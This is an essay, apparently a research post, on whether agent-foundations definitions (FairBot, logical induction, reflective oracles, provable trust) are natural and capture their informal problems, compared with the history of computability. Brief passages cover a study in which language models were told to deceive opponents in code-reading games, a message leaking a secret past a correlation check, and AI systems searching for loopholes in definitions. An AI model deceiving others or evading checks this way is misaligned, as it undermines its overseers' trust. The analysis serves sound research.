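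Barasz and colleagues developed their paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Some of them had also worked on the obstacle, but they say the paper was inspired by alternatives to the standard theories of rational choice. The forum writers had missed earlier work. In the thread *AI cooperation is already studied in academia*, one of them describes "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

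So the cooperation result wasn't an unexpected benefit of work on the obstacle. Hallett's test credits a theory for solving problems it wasn't designed to solve, so that work gets no credit for the result. Löb's theorem does get credit, because Löb published it in 1955 to solve a problem posed by the logician Leon Henkin, without prisoner's dilemmas in mind. FairBot gets none for cooperating with its copy, since it was designed to do that. Critch's theorem could earn credit later if it solves a problem in formal verification software, a possible application mentioned in the paper's abstract.

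### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can read such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names removed and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled.

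Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a run's ten stages, both models saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the new programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where that helped. They did ten runs for each pairing, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins.

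The programs examined their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which more successful types spread. Both cooperative and deceptive types could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, while plain payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game.

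This experiment tests the setting but not the theorems. The study used no formal verification, and its games were repeated, which gives players a reason to cooperate even if they can't read code. Human programmers take shortcuts too. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you", even though a program that defects could contain the same string.

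Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations that are closer to the theory, using eight fixed programs instead of language models. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with full access to code, every population ended in full cooperation, and the bounded FairBot made up at least one ninth of the population in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The outcomes of two match-ups depend on the open problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption about those outcomes, 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

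The simulations also limited what the programs could learn about each other. In one series, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Cooperation appeared abruptly once the available information removed 48% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. Because the simulations take the result of each match-up from the theorems, they can show what follows if programs behave as the theorems require, but not whether programs written by language models would search for proofs.

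## Are the definitions natural and fruitful? A comparison with computability

Someone can accept every theorem about FairBot or the reservoir program and still doubt that the definitions in those theorems describe anything important. The best precedent for getting a definition right is computability. Before the 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a mechanical calculation, but without a definition nobody could prove that a problem had no mechanical solution. Three people then proposed definitions within a few years.

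### Three definitions of a mechanical calculation

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, used the λ-calculus, a notation in which everything, including numbers, is a function. The number 2 is the operation of applying a function twice, and adding 2 and 3 means applying a function three times and then twice more.

Gödel used equations, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. The equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 determine every sum, because anyone can work out sums such as 2 + 2 from them by substitution. A function is *general recursive* if a finite list of equations determines all its values in this way.

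Turing used his machines. A machine can add two rows of strokes separated by a blank square by writing a stroke in the blank and erasing the last stroke.

Church suggested in 1933–34 that the computable functions are exactly those the λ-calculus can define. He and his student Stephen Kleene had tested many functions that seemed computable, and the λ-calculus could define all of them. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and thought someone should first state axioms for the informal idea of computability. He wasn't sure his own definition covered every computable function either.

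Church and Kleene then proved that their definition and Gödel's pick out the same functions, and Turing proved that his does too. The proofs translate each definition into another. For example, equations can describe a machine's tape after each step, and a machine can carry out substitutions in equations.

This agreement was impressive, but all three definitions could have left out the same thing. According to Szabo's *Human and Machine Computation*, it was Turing's 1936 analysis of human calculation that convinced Gödel. Turing asked what limits a person calculating with pencil and paper must obey. They can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many some would look almost identical. They can take in only a small part of the paper at once and move only a limited distance before looking again. A machine can imitate each step that obeys these limits, so it can imitate the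 whole calculation. In a 1937 review, Church granted that Turing's definition had "the advantage of making the identification with effectiveness in the ordinary sense evident immediately".

Mathematicians later used the definition of computability to settle problems it was not made for, including two that were not about machines or formal logic. In 1911 Max Dehn asked for a procedure that determines whether two sequences of operations in a group have the same effect. In the 1950s Pyotr Novikov and William Boone proved that some groups have no such procedure. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no procedure can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

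### Squeezing an informal idea between two exact ones

Turing's analysis is persuasive, but is it a proof? Georg Kreisel showed in a 1967 paper that something can be proved about an informal idea, in his case logical validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces that paper's influence, and *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) sets out the method.

Call an argument valid if no reinterpretation of its names and predicates makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This is vague, because it doesn't specify which reinterpretations count. (Can they involve infinite collections of any size?) For arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", Kreisel didn't need to answer that question, because he could rely on three facts:

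1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system, it is valid, because every rule of the system preserves truth.
2. If an argument is valid, no reinterpretation *about the numbers 0, 1, 2, …* makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
3. If no reinterpretation about these numbers does so, the argument has a proof. This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

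So an argument is valid exactly when it has a proof, and exactly when it has no counterexample in the numbers. The argument "everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" is invalid, because if we read "admires" as "is less than", the premise is true of the numbers and the conclusion is false. The reverse argument, from "there is someone whom everyone admires" to "everyone admires someone", has a short proof, so it is valid. Facts 1 to 3 guarantee that every first-order argument has either a proof or a counterexample in the numbers, even though the informal definition of validity was vague.

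Smith warns against expecting too much from this. Untrained intuition does not clearly settle whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. Someone first has to decide that validity is a matter of form, and the squeezing argument applies only to the resulting notion. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes go further and argue that the existence of several formal semantics for the same arguments challenges the method, and *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* concludes that the method fails to single out one informal notion of validity. Both objections seem right about untrained intuition, but they are weaker against Smith's more modest claim.

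In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) argues that the same method works for computability, which he admits is a minority view. Half of the squeeze is easy, because every general recursive function is computable. The other half needs an exact condition that *every* mechanical calculation obviously meets. Turing's fixed tape is too strict for this, because people who calculate by hand insert new pages and throw old ones away. Smith therefore looks for looser limits that are still tight enough to prove that every function computable within them is recursive.

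### How a definition earns the name "natural"

Most definitions have no squeezing argument to support them, but mathematicians still call some natural and others artificial. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden asks whether this distinction is more than a matter of taste. His main example is the Legendre symbol, which Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced in 1798, according to CTNT's *Background on Quadratic Reciprocity* (2024).

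Divide the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7, and the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are "squares modulo 7", while 3, 5 and 6 are not. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (n/p) is 1 if n has the same remainder as some square and p doesn't divide n, −1 if n has the same remainder as no square, and 0 if p divides n. The law of quadratic reciprocity then fits on one line. For any two different odd primes p and q,

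(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4).

For example, if p = 3 and q = 7, then (3/7) is −1, and (7/3) is 1 because 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Their product is −1, which equals the right-hand side, (−1)³. The law is surprising because there seems to be no reason for squares modulo 3 to be related to squares modulo 7.

Without the symbol, the law needs separate cases. A sceptic could say that the symbol only hides these cases in its definition, and that one could "unify" anything this way. Tappenden compares such a unification to a theory of things that are either milkshakes or Saturn.

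He answers with mathematical results. The symbol respects multiplication, so that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). For example, 3 and 5 are both non-squares modulo 7, and their product, 15, leaves remainder 1, which is a square. The symbol also let Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet reduce the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two. Most importantly, mathematicians who looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers eventually reached Emil Artin's much more general reciprocity law, which has its own symbol that becomes Legendre's in the case of squares. Tappenden concludes that whether a definition is natural is a mathematical question, which nobody can answer just by looking at how the definition is written.

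His other example is the word "prime". At school, a prime is a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Alternatively, a number greater than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. These definitions agree for whole numbers, but not when the subject is extended to numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Among these numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 still meets the school definition but fails the alternative one, because it divides the second product without dividing either of its factors. Number theorists kept the word "prime" for the alternative definition because their most important results depend on it.

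### What this changes in Lakatos's standard

Lakatos's favourite definitions came from proofs. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, tested how common that is by studying ten definitions of randomness (counting variants) from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems such as gases. Ergodic theory supplies much of the mathematics of chaos.

Only one of the ten, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, was proof-generated. It measures how much information a system produces per step. Repeated tosses of a fair coin produce one bit per toss, and rolls of a fair four-sided die produce two bits per roll. An older method of comparison could not distinguish these systems, but their different entropies prove that they are not equivalent, because equivalent systems must have the same entropy. The proof works only if the definition takes the highest value over all ways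 of coding the system's states, because the value for one convenient coding would not be enough to show that the systems differ.

Even this definition had another justification, since it captures an idea of randomness that people already cared about. Werndl found three justifications that did not depend on a proof:

- *The definition captures an idea useful for understanding nature.* "Strong mixing" makes exact what happens when a drop of dye spreads evenly through a fluid.
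- *It is equivalent to a condition that people already valued.* Eberhard Hopf asked when two copies of a system, side by side, have a property called ergodicity, and the answer was "weak mixing".
- *It removes a redundant condition from an accepted definition.*

*The Formulation and Justification of Mathematical Definitions Illustrated By Deterministic Chaos* (Werndl, 2009) reports the same three kinds of justification for another group of definitions of chaos. Werndl thinks nearly every field of mathematics has a similar mixture of justifications. She bases this on her own knowledge of mathematics, not a survey, but Turing's definition of computability supports her, since it came from an analysis of human calculation and not from the needs of a proof.

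Lakatos's standard therefore needs loosening. A definition that came from a proof has a good justification, but one that didn't may be just as good. It makes more sense to ask what reason supports a definition, and whether that is the reason people give. Werndl argues that some philosophers gave the wrong reason for a definition of randomness. Its author had chosen it because it was equivalent to an earlier definition, but these philosophers took it to express an intuitive idea. Researchers in agent foundations could easily make the same mistake, because a definition can meet a list of desiderata without capturing the idea that prompted the list.

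The history of computability and Tappenden's examples suggest three tests of a definition once people have begun to use it:

- *Agreement*: definitions that people reached independently turn out to be equivalent.
- *Stability*: small changes to the definition leave the main theorems standing.
- *Reach*: the definition does work in fields where nobody was looking for it.

Computability passes all three tests. It passes the stability test because machines with several tapes, or with a two-dimensional grid instead of a tape, compute the same functions as Turing's one-tape machines.

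### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and four colleagues published the logical induction criterion in 2016. It applies to a program that posts a price between 0 and 1 every day for each mathematical sentence, as though selling tickets that pay 1 if the sentence is true. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells tickets in response to the prices. The pricing program is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. For example, if it kept pricing sentences like "this distant digit of π is a 7" well above 1/10, a trader could profit by selling those tickets, unless the digits have some pattern that makes 7s more common.

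*Agreement has not been shown so far.* Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors have many properties that people had wanted separately. For example, their prices converge, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. This resembles Church's early evidence, since it shows that one definition covers many cases. Agreement would require more, such as a proof that some independently chosen list of properties implies that no trader can profit. No such result seems to be known.

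The definition is mostly stable under changes to what counts as "efficient". A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. The theorems would carry over if traders were allowed exponential time instead, because prices that withstand these stronger traders also withstand the weaker ones. But the limit can't be removed altogether. No program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, so a trader with unlimited time could always search for a sentence priced on the wrong side of 1/2 and bet on it.

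A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a trader could exploit the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 1/2" by buying when the price is below 1/2, when the sentence is true, and selling otherwise, when it is false. It would gain at least 1/2 every day. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must order nothing at some price in between, and the market can set that price. The condition has the same role as the open intervals in the probabilistic reflection principle.

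The definition has a little reach beyond its original problem. In 2023 Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer used a related idea to define rationality for agents that choose actions instead of pricing sentences. But Demski belongs to the same small community, and it is hard to find a use further from the original work.

### Reflective oracles

The oracles partly meet the criterion of agreement. John Nash defined his equilibrium in 1950 without any interest in programs that refer to themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to get from oracles to equilibria and back, and therefore connect two concepts with separate histories. But this is weaker evidence than the agreement between Church and Turing, because the oracle's inventors were trying to recover game theory, and quite different devices might also do so.

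*The definition is stable under the changes people have tried.* The original oracles answered queries about programs that output 0 or 1. Wyeth and colleagues extended them to programs with any finite set of outputs, which made their proofs more elegant. The oracles must still be free to randomise on borderline queries, because this keeps self-reference consistent.

The oracles have reach beyond their original purpose, but only among theories of ideal agents. Researchers have used them for sequences of decisions, the grain of truth problem and self-predicting agents. None of these uses is as far from the original purpose as polynomial equations are from Turing's machines.

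### Trust as provable soundness

The definitions do not agree, since neither Weaver's alternative (assertibility) nor that of Demski and colleagues (no wish to modify the successor) is equivalent to provable soundness. For example, an agent can have no wish to modify a successor even when it can't prove that the successor is sound.

Löb's theorem is stable, since it holds for Peano arithmetic, for set theory and, in Critch's version, for proofs of limited length. The definition of trust is not, because restricting trust to safety properties is enough to allow an endless chain of successors. Small changes in what "trust" means therefore decide whether there is an obstacle.

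Soundness has reach, but not as a definition of trust. Logicians found the concept useful long before anyone connected it with successor agents, which suggests that it is natural, but not that trust consists of it. Löb's theorem explains why FairBots cooperate, but a FairBot doesn't need to trust its opponent's reasoning in general.

### Is agent foundations like early computer science?

In *Agent foundations*, Altair compares his field with the theory of computation. He argues that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they no longer had to check with reality to make progress on important questions. He doubts that Archimedes could have found the theory, because he lacked the experiences that point towards the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, who knew nothing about transistors, could have found it without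 more experiments if they'd had the right concept.

In the long critical reply under his post, a commenter says that this puts "the cart before the horse". Computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, since many other ideas that seem clear have proved hard to formalise. The comparison assumes that agency is like computation in this way, but nobody knows yet whether it is. Another commenter suggests that agency may be more like complex systems, where people can prove some things but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

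Altair partly concedes the point in his post, where he says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. His history also needs correcting. He wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing recalled that Turing was trying to answer Hilbert's question about logic, and Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version.

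The critic seems right about the current state of the field. Altair's description fits computability after 1936, but trust is closer to where computability was in 1934, with several candidate definitions and no argument that would satisfy someone as demanding as Gödel. Reflective oracles are further along, but they lack anything like Turing's analysis of a person computing by hand.

Altair is right that this analysis required no experiment, but Turing still based it on what people can and can't do when they calculate, and anyone could check his description against their own experience. A comparable argument about trust would start from how people or machines come to rely on one another's reasoning, and show that any such process must meet some exact condition.

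## Do the theorems capture the informal problems?

Without an analysis like Turing's, people need another way to find out whether a definition fails to capture the concept it is meant to define. Lakatos thought informal mathematics could provide one, because an informal result can count against a formal theory even if every proof in it is correct.

### Heuristic falsifiers

Lakatos made this argument in "A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?", which he submitted to a journal in 1967 and was published after his death. Shaffer (2015), in *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains that Lakatos distinguished two kinds of theory. In a Euclidean theory, people are certain of the axioms, and truth passes down from them to the theorems. In a quasi-empirical theory, the axioms are conjectures, and when a consequence turns out to be false,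 the falsity passes up to them. Lakatos thought that mathematics was quasi-empirical. Physics is too, but its theories are refuted by observing what happens at a particular place and time, and mathematics has no such observations.

Lakatos proposed two substitutes. A *logical falsifier* is a contradiction derived within the theory. A *heuristic falsifier* is a result of informal mathematics that contradicts a theorem of the theory meant to formalize that mathematics.

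For example, we can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the new theory is too, so it has no logical falsifier. But the new theory proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, although none of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on does. The informal conviction that Peano arithmetic is consistent therefore counts against the new theory as an account of the natural numbers.

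Lakatos admitted that a heuristic falsifier only suggests a refutation, because people can side with the formal theory instead. For example, in Georg Cantor's set theory there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since doubling pairs each whole number with exactly one even number. This conflicted with the belief, which once seemed obvious, that a whole is always larger than its part. Mathematicians kept the theory and gave up the belief for infinite collections.

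Koetsier objected that Lakatos never managed to say what the falsifiers in mathematics are. Shaffer replies that they are imaginary objects, like the solids in the dialogue about Euler's formula. This reply suits agent foundations, where researchers mostly test definitions on imaginary agents. In the procrastination paradox, for example, an agent that wants a button pressed but puts it off forever is reasoning badly, even if its theory permits every step. Another example is the player in matching pennies who always plays heads, which is optimal by the player's own beliefs but poor play by anyone else's standards.

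Some cases are less clear. Barasz and colleagues considered it a serious fault that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but someone who thinks cooperators deserve cooperation would see nothing to fix.

If bad consequences count against a definition, good ones might count in its favour. Bertrand Russell thought so, and held that people believe some axioms chiefly because of what follows from them. Lakatos rejected this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a few years later he urged Popper to accept a similar principle for science, that successful predictions are a sign that a theory is near the truth. If that is acceptable in science, it may be acceptable in mathematics too. It seems reasonable to trust a definition more after it has given the right answer in many cases where it could have gone wrong, since otherwise researchers could learn only that their definitions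 were bad.

### Proofs before and after a formal theory

In *What does a mathematical proof prove?* (1978), Lakatos divided the proofs that mathematicians and logicians accept into *pre-formal*, *formal* and *post-formal* proofs. The rubber-sheet argument for Euler's formula is pre-formal, because nobody has listed the axioms or rules of inference it uses. A formal proof is a list of lines that a machine can check. A post-formal proof is an informal argument about a formal theory. Löb's theorem has such a proof, which uses ordinary mathematical reasoning to establish what a formal theory can prove.

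Lakatos thought formal proofs were completely reliable, but that it was less certain what they were reliable about. He also denied that an informal proof is just a formal one with gaps. In a passage Currie quotes, he compares this mistake to that of early educationalists who saw children as miniature adults and so never studied how children behave. *Prove—once more and again* (1997) likewise distinguishes two meanings of "mathematical proof" and calls the connection between them an unsolved problem.

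In most of mathematics, the connection works well in practice. Logicians had a huge stock of accepted proofs on which to test their formal systems, and they adjusted the systems when those proofs could not be formalised. Researchers in agent foundations have no comparable stock of accepted judgements about which successors a program ought to trust. They have a few vivid cases, such as the button, but they disagree a good deal about the rest.

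Most of the field's theorems have post-formal proofs, which can go wrong in two ways. The reasoning may contain a mistake, as in the 2022 claim about a program that was supposed to cooperate with CooperateBot. A proof assistant can catch such mistakes, as Lean did in that case. The definitions may also fail to capture the informal problem, which Lean can't detect because it takes the definitions as given.

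### What the formal questions leave out

The table compares three informal questions with the formal questions that researchers answered.

| Informal question | Formal question | What the formal question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| When should an agent trust a successor? | Can the agent prove that whatever its successor proves is true? | Competence, experience and degrees of trust |
| How do players come to understand one another? | Do players who share a reflective oracle learn to predict one another? | How strangers come to have matching expectations |
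| What is sound judgement when time is limited? | Can an efficient trader make unlimited profit from the prices at limited risk? | Any guarantee for a particular day |

Provable soundness is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. Suppose a reservoir controller reasons in a sound theory but takes a week to find each proof. Everything it proves is true, but it would respond too late to a storm, so nobody would trust it with the gates. People also trust many things, such as calculators, without a proof that they are sound.

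A defender can handle the case of the slow controller by adding speed to the list of desiderata, but trust without proof is harder to accommodate. Still, the formal question captures an important part of the informal one. A record of a million good decisions doesn't rule out a fault that appears only in new conditions, and a program that keeps rewriting itself may well encounter them.

The question about players lost more when it was formalized. Two strangers who meet in a corridor may step the same way once or twice before one waits and they pass. This is one of the simplest cases of people learning to predict each other, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the strangers have no common oracle. The case shows how little the theorem covers of something it was meant to explain, though it doesn't refute the theorem. The same is true of the picture frame and Euler's formula once the formula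 is restricted to simple polyhedra. The theorem does establish that players can predict one another without an endless regress, which had been in serious doubt.

For logical induction, we can prove that the gap exists. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days with nonsense, such as 0.99 for "2 + 2 = 5", the result is still a logical inductor. Suppose some trader could make unlimited profit from the altered prices at limited risk. Then a second trader could wait out the first billion days and then place the same orders as the first. Their results would differ only by the finite amount the first trader gained or lost in those days, so the second trader could make unlimited profit from the original prices at limited risk. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out.

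The criterion therefore allows a program to give absurd answers for longer than anyone could wait. If the criterion is meant to define good judgement under time limits, this is a heuristic falsifier. A defender could say that it is only one requirement among several, and that a good reasoner at least shouldn't be exploitable forever. But no finite record of prices can violate that requirement, so we can't use it to tell a good reasoner from a bad one on any record people could inspect.

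The criterion does have consequences for reasoning in limited time, though. Suppose an efficient program lists one theorem for each day. The price a logical inductor gives each theorem on its day approaches 1 as the days go by, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time. The inductor thus learns to recognise theorems before it can prove them, which is part of what people mean by judgement, but the criterion sets no limit on how long this learning takes.

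### Momentum and fitness

Better definitions might close these gaps, or there might be no short definition that fits reasoning. The researcher Richard Ngo raised the second possibility in September 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality".

Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but it has no simple equation because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its environment. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects reasoning and intelligence to be more like momentum, but Ngo expected them to be more like fitness because human minds and neural networks are messy. He thought his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to this view.

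A conversation about morality prompted the essay. Ngo told a friend that he could accept some contradictions among his moral preferences. The friend replied that this was like intuiting that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting that as an axiom. Ngo answered that moral preferences are more like tastes in food. Someone might want their tastes to be consistent, but might ignore that wish if the tastes were strong enough. If the friend is right, agents should become more coherent as they become more intelligent, and theorems about perfectly coherent agents describe what they will increasingly resemble. But an agent could be extremely capable without ever resembling the one in the theorems if Ngo is right.

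A reader of the essay replied with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets follow a simple mathematical rule, and guesses that they move in circles. The other insists that the world is too complicated for rules without exceptions. The first group is wrong about the circles but right to look for a simple rule. The story is a fair defence of trying, but the fact that people eventually found a simple rule for planets doesn't show that there is one for agency.

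Fitness itself may be a better reply to Ngo. Biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness from a description of its body, but they have a successful mathematical theory of what happens *given* the fitness of each variant. If one variant leaves 10% more descendants per generation than another, its numbers relative to the other grow by a factor of about 117 in 50 generations (1.1⁵⁰). Similarly, a theory of trust might explain how trust passes along a chain of successors without explaining what makes the first one trustworthy. Fallenstein's endless chain is roughly this kind of result.

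The debate that followed was hard to settle because, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, people disagreed even about what the disagreement was. One critic of the essay thought becoming a firm anti-realist wouldn't much change their view of MIRI's research. Ngo later changed his position dramatically and came to endorse something very close to the realism he had described. He now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Neither his earlier scepticism nor his later realism is evidence about whether any particular theorem captures its problem, because an opinion about whether minds are messy doesn't show whether provable soundness is a good definition of trust.

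### Does the problem matter for real AI systems?

A different complaint is that the problem is unimportant, even if the theorems capture it well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned outside reviews of several MIRI papers before deciding on a grant. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research. It still gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it made a much larger grant, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

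Judging progress requires different evidence from judging potential. An academic reviewer can judge whether a theorem is correct, difficult and new. But a reviewer with no special knowledge of how people will build advanced AI can't say much about whether the theorem will matter for it, however impressive the theorem is.

Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, explained in 2017 why he was less optimistic than MIRI. He thought developers might train systems to reason as careful people do, without first having a theory of ideal reasoning. This objection would apply even if every definition were perfect. The commenter who wanted any theory of agency to first explain humans or current AI models was making both complaints.

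In 2018 Yudkowsky answered the complaint about relevance with a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", set in a world where people want to send a rocket to the Moon but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. A group of mathematicians studies how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth forever. A critic objects that rockets aren't cannonballs and that nobody plans to fire a cannonball around the Earth. The mathematicians reply that they don't yet know how to aim a rocket at the Moon even in principle, and that someone who can't understand the simple case won't understand the real one.

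This explains well why research on unrealistic agents could be useful. But the cannonball is a good idealisation because it leaves out the air and keeps gravity. Near the surface of an airless Earth, it must travel at

√(gr) ≈ √(9.8 m/s² × 6,370,000 m) ≈ 7.9 km/s,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the Earth's radius. The same law, with a larger r and a smaller g, gives the speed of a real satellite. For the Löbian obstacle, the dispute is about whether the proof requirement is more like gravity or more like the cannon. Fallenstein and Soares think that similar difficulties will appear without formal proofs, which would make self-trust the gravity and proof the cannon. The analogy can't establish that they are right.

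Demski and Garrabrant make a more modest case in "Embedded Agency", an illustrated series from 2018. They aim to reduce confusion about agents that are part of the world they act in. They don't predict that any particular puzzle they describe will cause an AI system to fail. This avoids the objection that nobody builds programs like FairBot, but makes the work harder to evaluate, because people can feel less confused without learning anything that would help them build or check a system.

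### Definitions that survive optimisation

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an approximate definition might not be enough, because a measure that works in ordinary cases often fails once someone searches hard for ways to score well on it. A school that rewards test results, for example, may raise them without educating its pupils better. Wentworth wants definitions that remain correct under such pressure, and thinks researchers have to find them by understanding the concept, since more data from ordinary cases won't reveal the failures.

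One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reveals about another. Suppose someone wants to make sure that a message Y reveals nothing about a secret X, and checks this by measuring their correlation, which is 0 if neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Then XY = X³, and the correlation is 0 because X and XY both average 0. But Y reveals whether X is 0. Mutual information is 0 only if Y reveals nothing about X, and here it is about 0.92 bits. A sender who wanted to leak the secret could therefore pass the correlation test, but not a test that required zero mutual information.

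Wentworth's argument connects the two complaints. If powerful AI systems will search for loopholes in whatever definition people give them, then a definition that fails even slightly to capture its problem is dangerous, and precise definitions matter even for systems that contain no proofs. But the argument doesn't show that agent foundations has found such definitions. It took little searching to find the slow reservoir controller, which meets the soundness requirement perfectly, or the logical inductor that meets its criterion despite a billion days of nonsense.

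### What evidence would bear on each complaint

A formalisation can be accurate but irrelevant. The theorem about two FairBots is correct, for instance, but it doesn't help with systems too complex to prove much about. A problem can also be urgent when its formalisation is poor. A company deciding whether to let an AI system train its own replacement faces a version of the reservoir problem, even if provable soundness is the wrong account of trust.

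To test whether a formalisation captures its informal problem, researchers can collect cases in which informal judgement is firm and look for one where the definition gives the wrong answer. They can do this without studying any AI system. It would help if people who did not write the definition chose the cases. A convincing repair would explain why the definition failed, as Fallenstein's restriction to safety properties does, whereas a list of exceptions would suggest that the definition was wrong from the start. An argument like Turing's would be much stronger evidence for a definition than a long list of cases it gets right.

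The practical importance of the procrastination paradox depends on how real systems behave. Experimenters could give a series of AI agents a task that one of them must eventually do, with no deadline, and let each agent either do it or leave it to a successor, while varying how reliable each agent believes its successor to be. If agents postponed the task more often when they trusted their successors more, and the task often went undone, the paradox would have appeared without any formal proofs. If agents did the task, or forgot it equally often at every level of trust, that would be some evidence against the paradox's practical importance.

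A defender could reply that the problem will appear only in more capable systems. That may be true, but the defender should then say which abilities are missing and what behaviour to expect once systems have them. Otherwise no result with current systems could count against the claim.

Even if the paradox did appear, the theory might not be useful, because engineers could set a deadline without knowing Löb's theorem. It would be better evidence of relevance if someone used the theory to predict a failure that ordinary testing had missed, or if developers changed a design because of a theorem. Dewey's view would gain support if developers kept finding and fixing such failures in increasingly capable systems without using the theory.

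## Do theorems that meet prior desiderata count as novel?

A typical result in agent foundations is a theorem that some definition meets a list of desiderata. Since the author wanted this result from the start, it is unclear how much credit the theorem deserves. Logical induction is the best case to study, because its list of desiderata is long and the main steps of its discovery are on record.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists seventeen desiderata for reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Many came from philosophers and statisticians writing about the problem since 1950. For example, a good reasoner's probabilities should come ever closer to obeying the laws of probability. About 30% of the claims it considers 30% likely should be true, and it should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present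 ones. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen: a program must be able to compute the probabilities, and nobody should in practice be able to win unlimited money from the reasoner. They then proved that ten others follow from these two.

### Four answers

A sceptic would say that none of this is novel. Someone who keeps changing a definition until it meets a list of desiderata may well succeed, and readers never see the versions that failed. Ancient astronomers could fit almost any planetary path by adding circles that turned on other circles, but they learned little from the fit about why planets move. A theorem that a definition has the desired properties may likewise be better evidence of its author's persistence than of how reasoning works.

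A more generous reply is that nobody knew whether the desiderata could be met together, so patience alone isn't enough. No reasoner can meet all seventeen. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a general law, it should approach certainty that the law holds. No computable process can do this for every such law if its probabilities also become coherent in the limit.

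Even a single desideratum can be hard to meet. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a test of how a reasoner assigns probabilities to facts such as the first digit of a number too large to compute. In suitable sequences of such numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2), and a good reasoner should settle on that probability. The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an approach inspired by Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours short programs. This approach fails the test, a result the post calls "surprising and insightful". It was therefore informative to learn that one reasoner could meet twelve desiderata.

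Use-novelty suggests the stricter answer that a property counts in a definition's favour only if nobody used it to choose the definition. If an author builds a property in, a bad definition will have it as surely as a good one. A property that nobody built in is harder to explain if the definition is arbitrary. Hallett's test is similar but more demanding, because the theory must solve a problem outside its original purpose.

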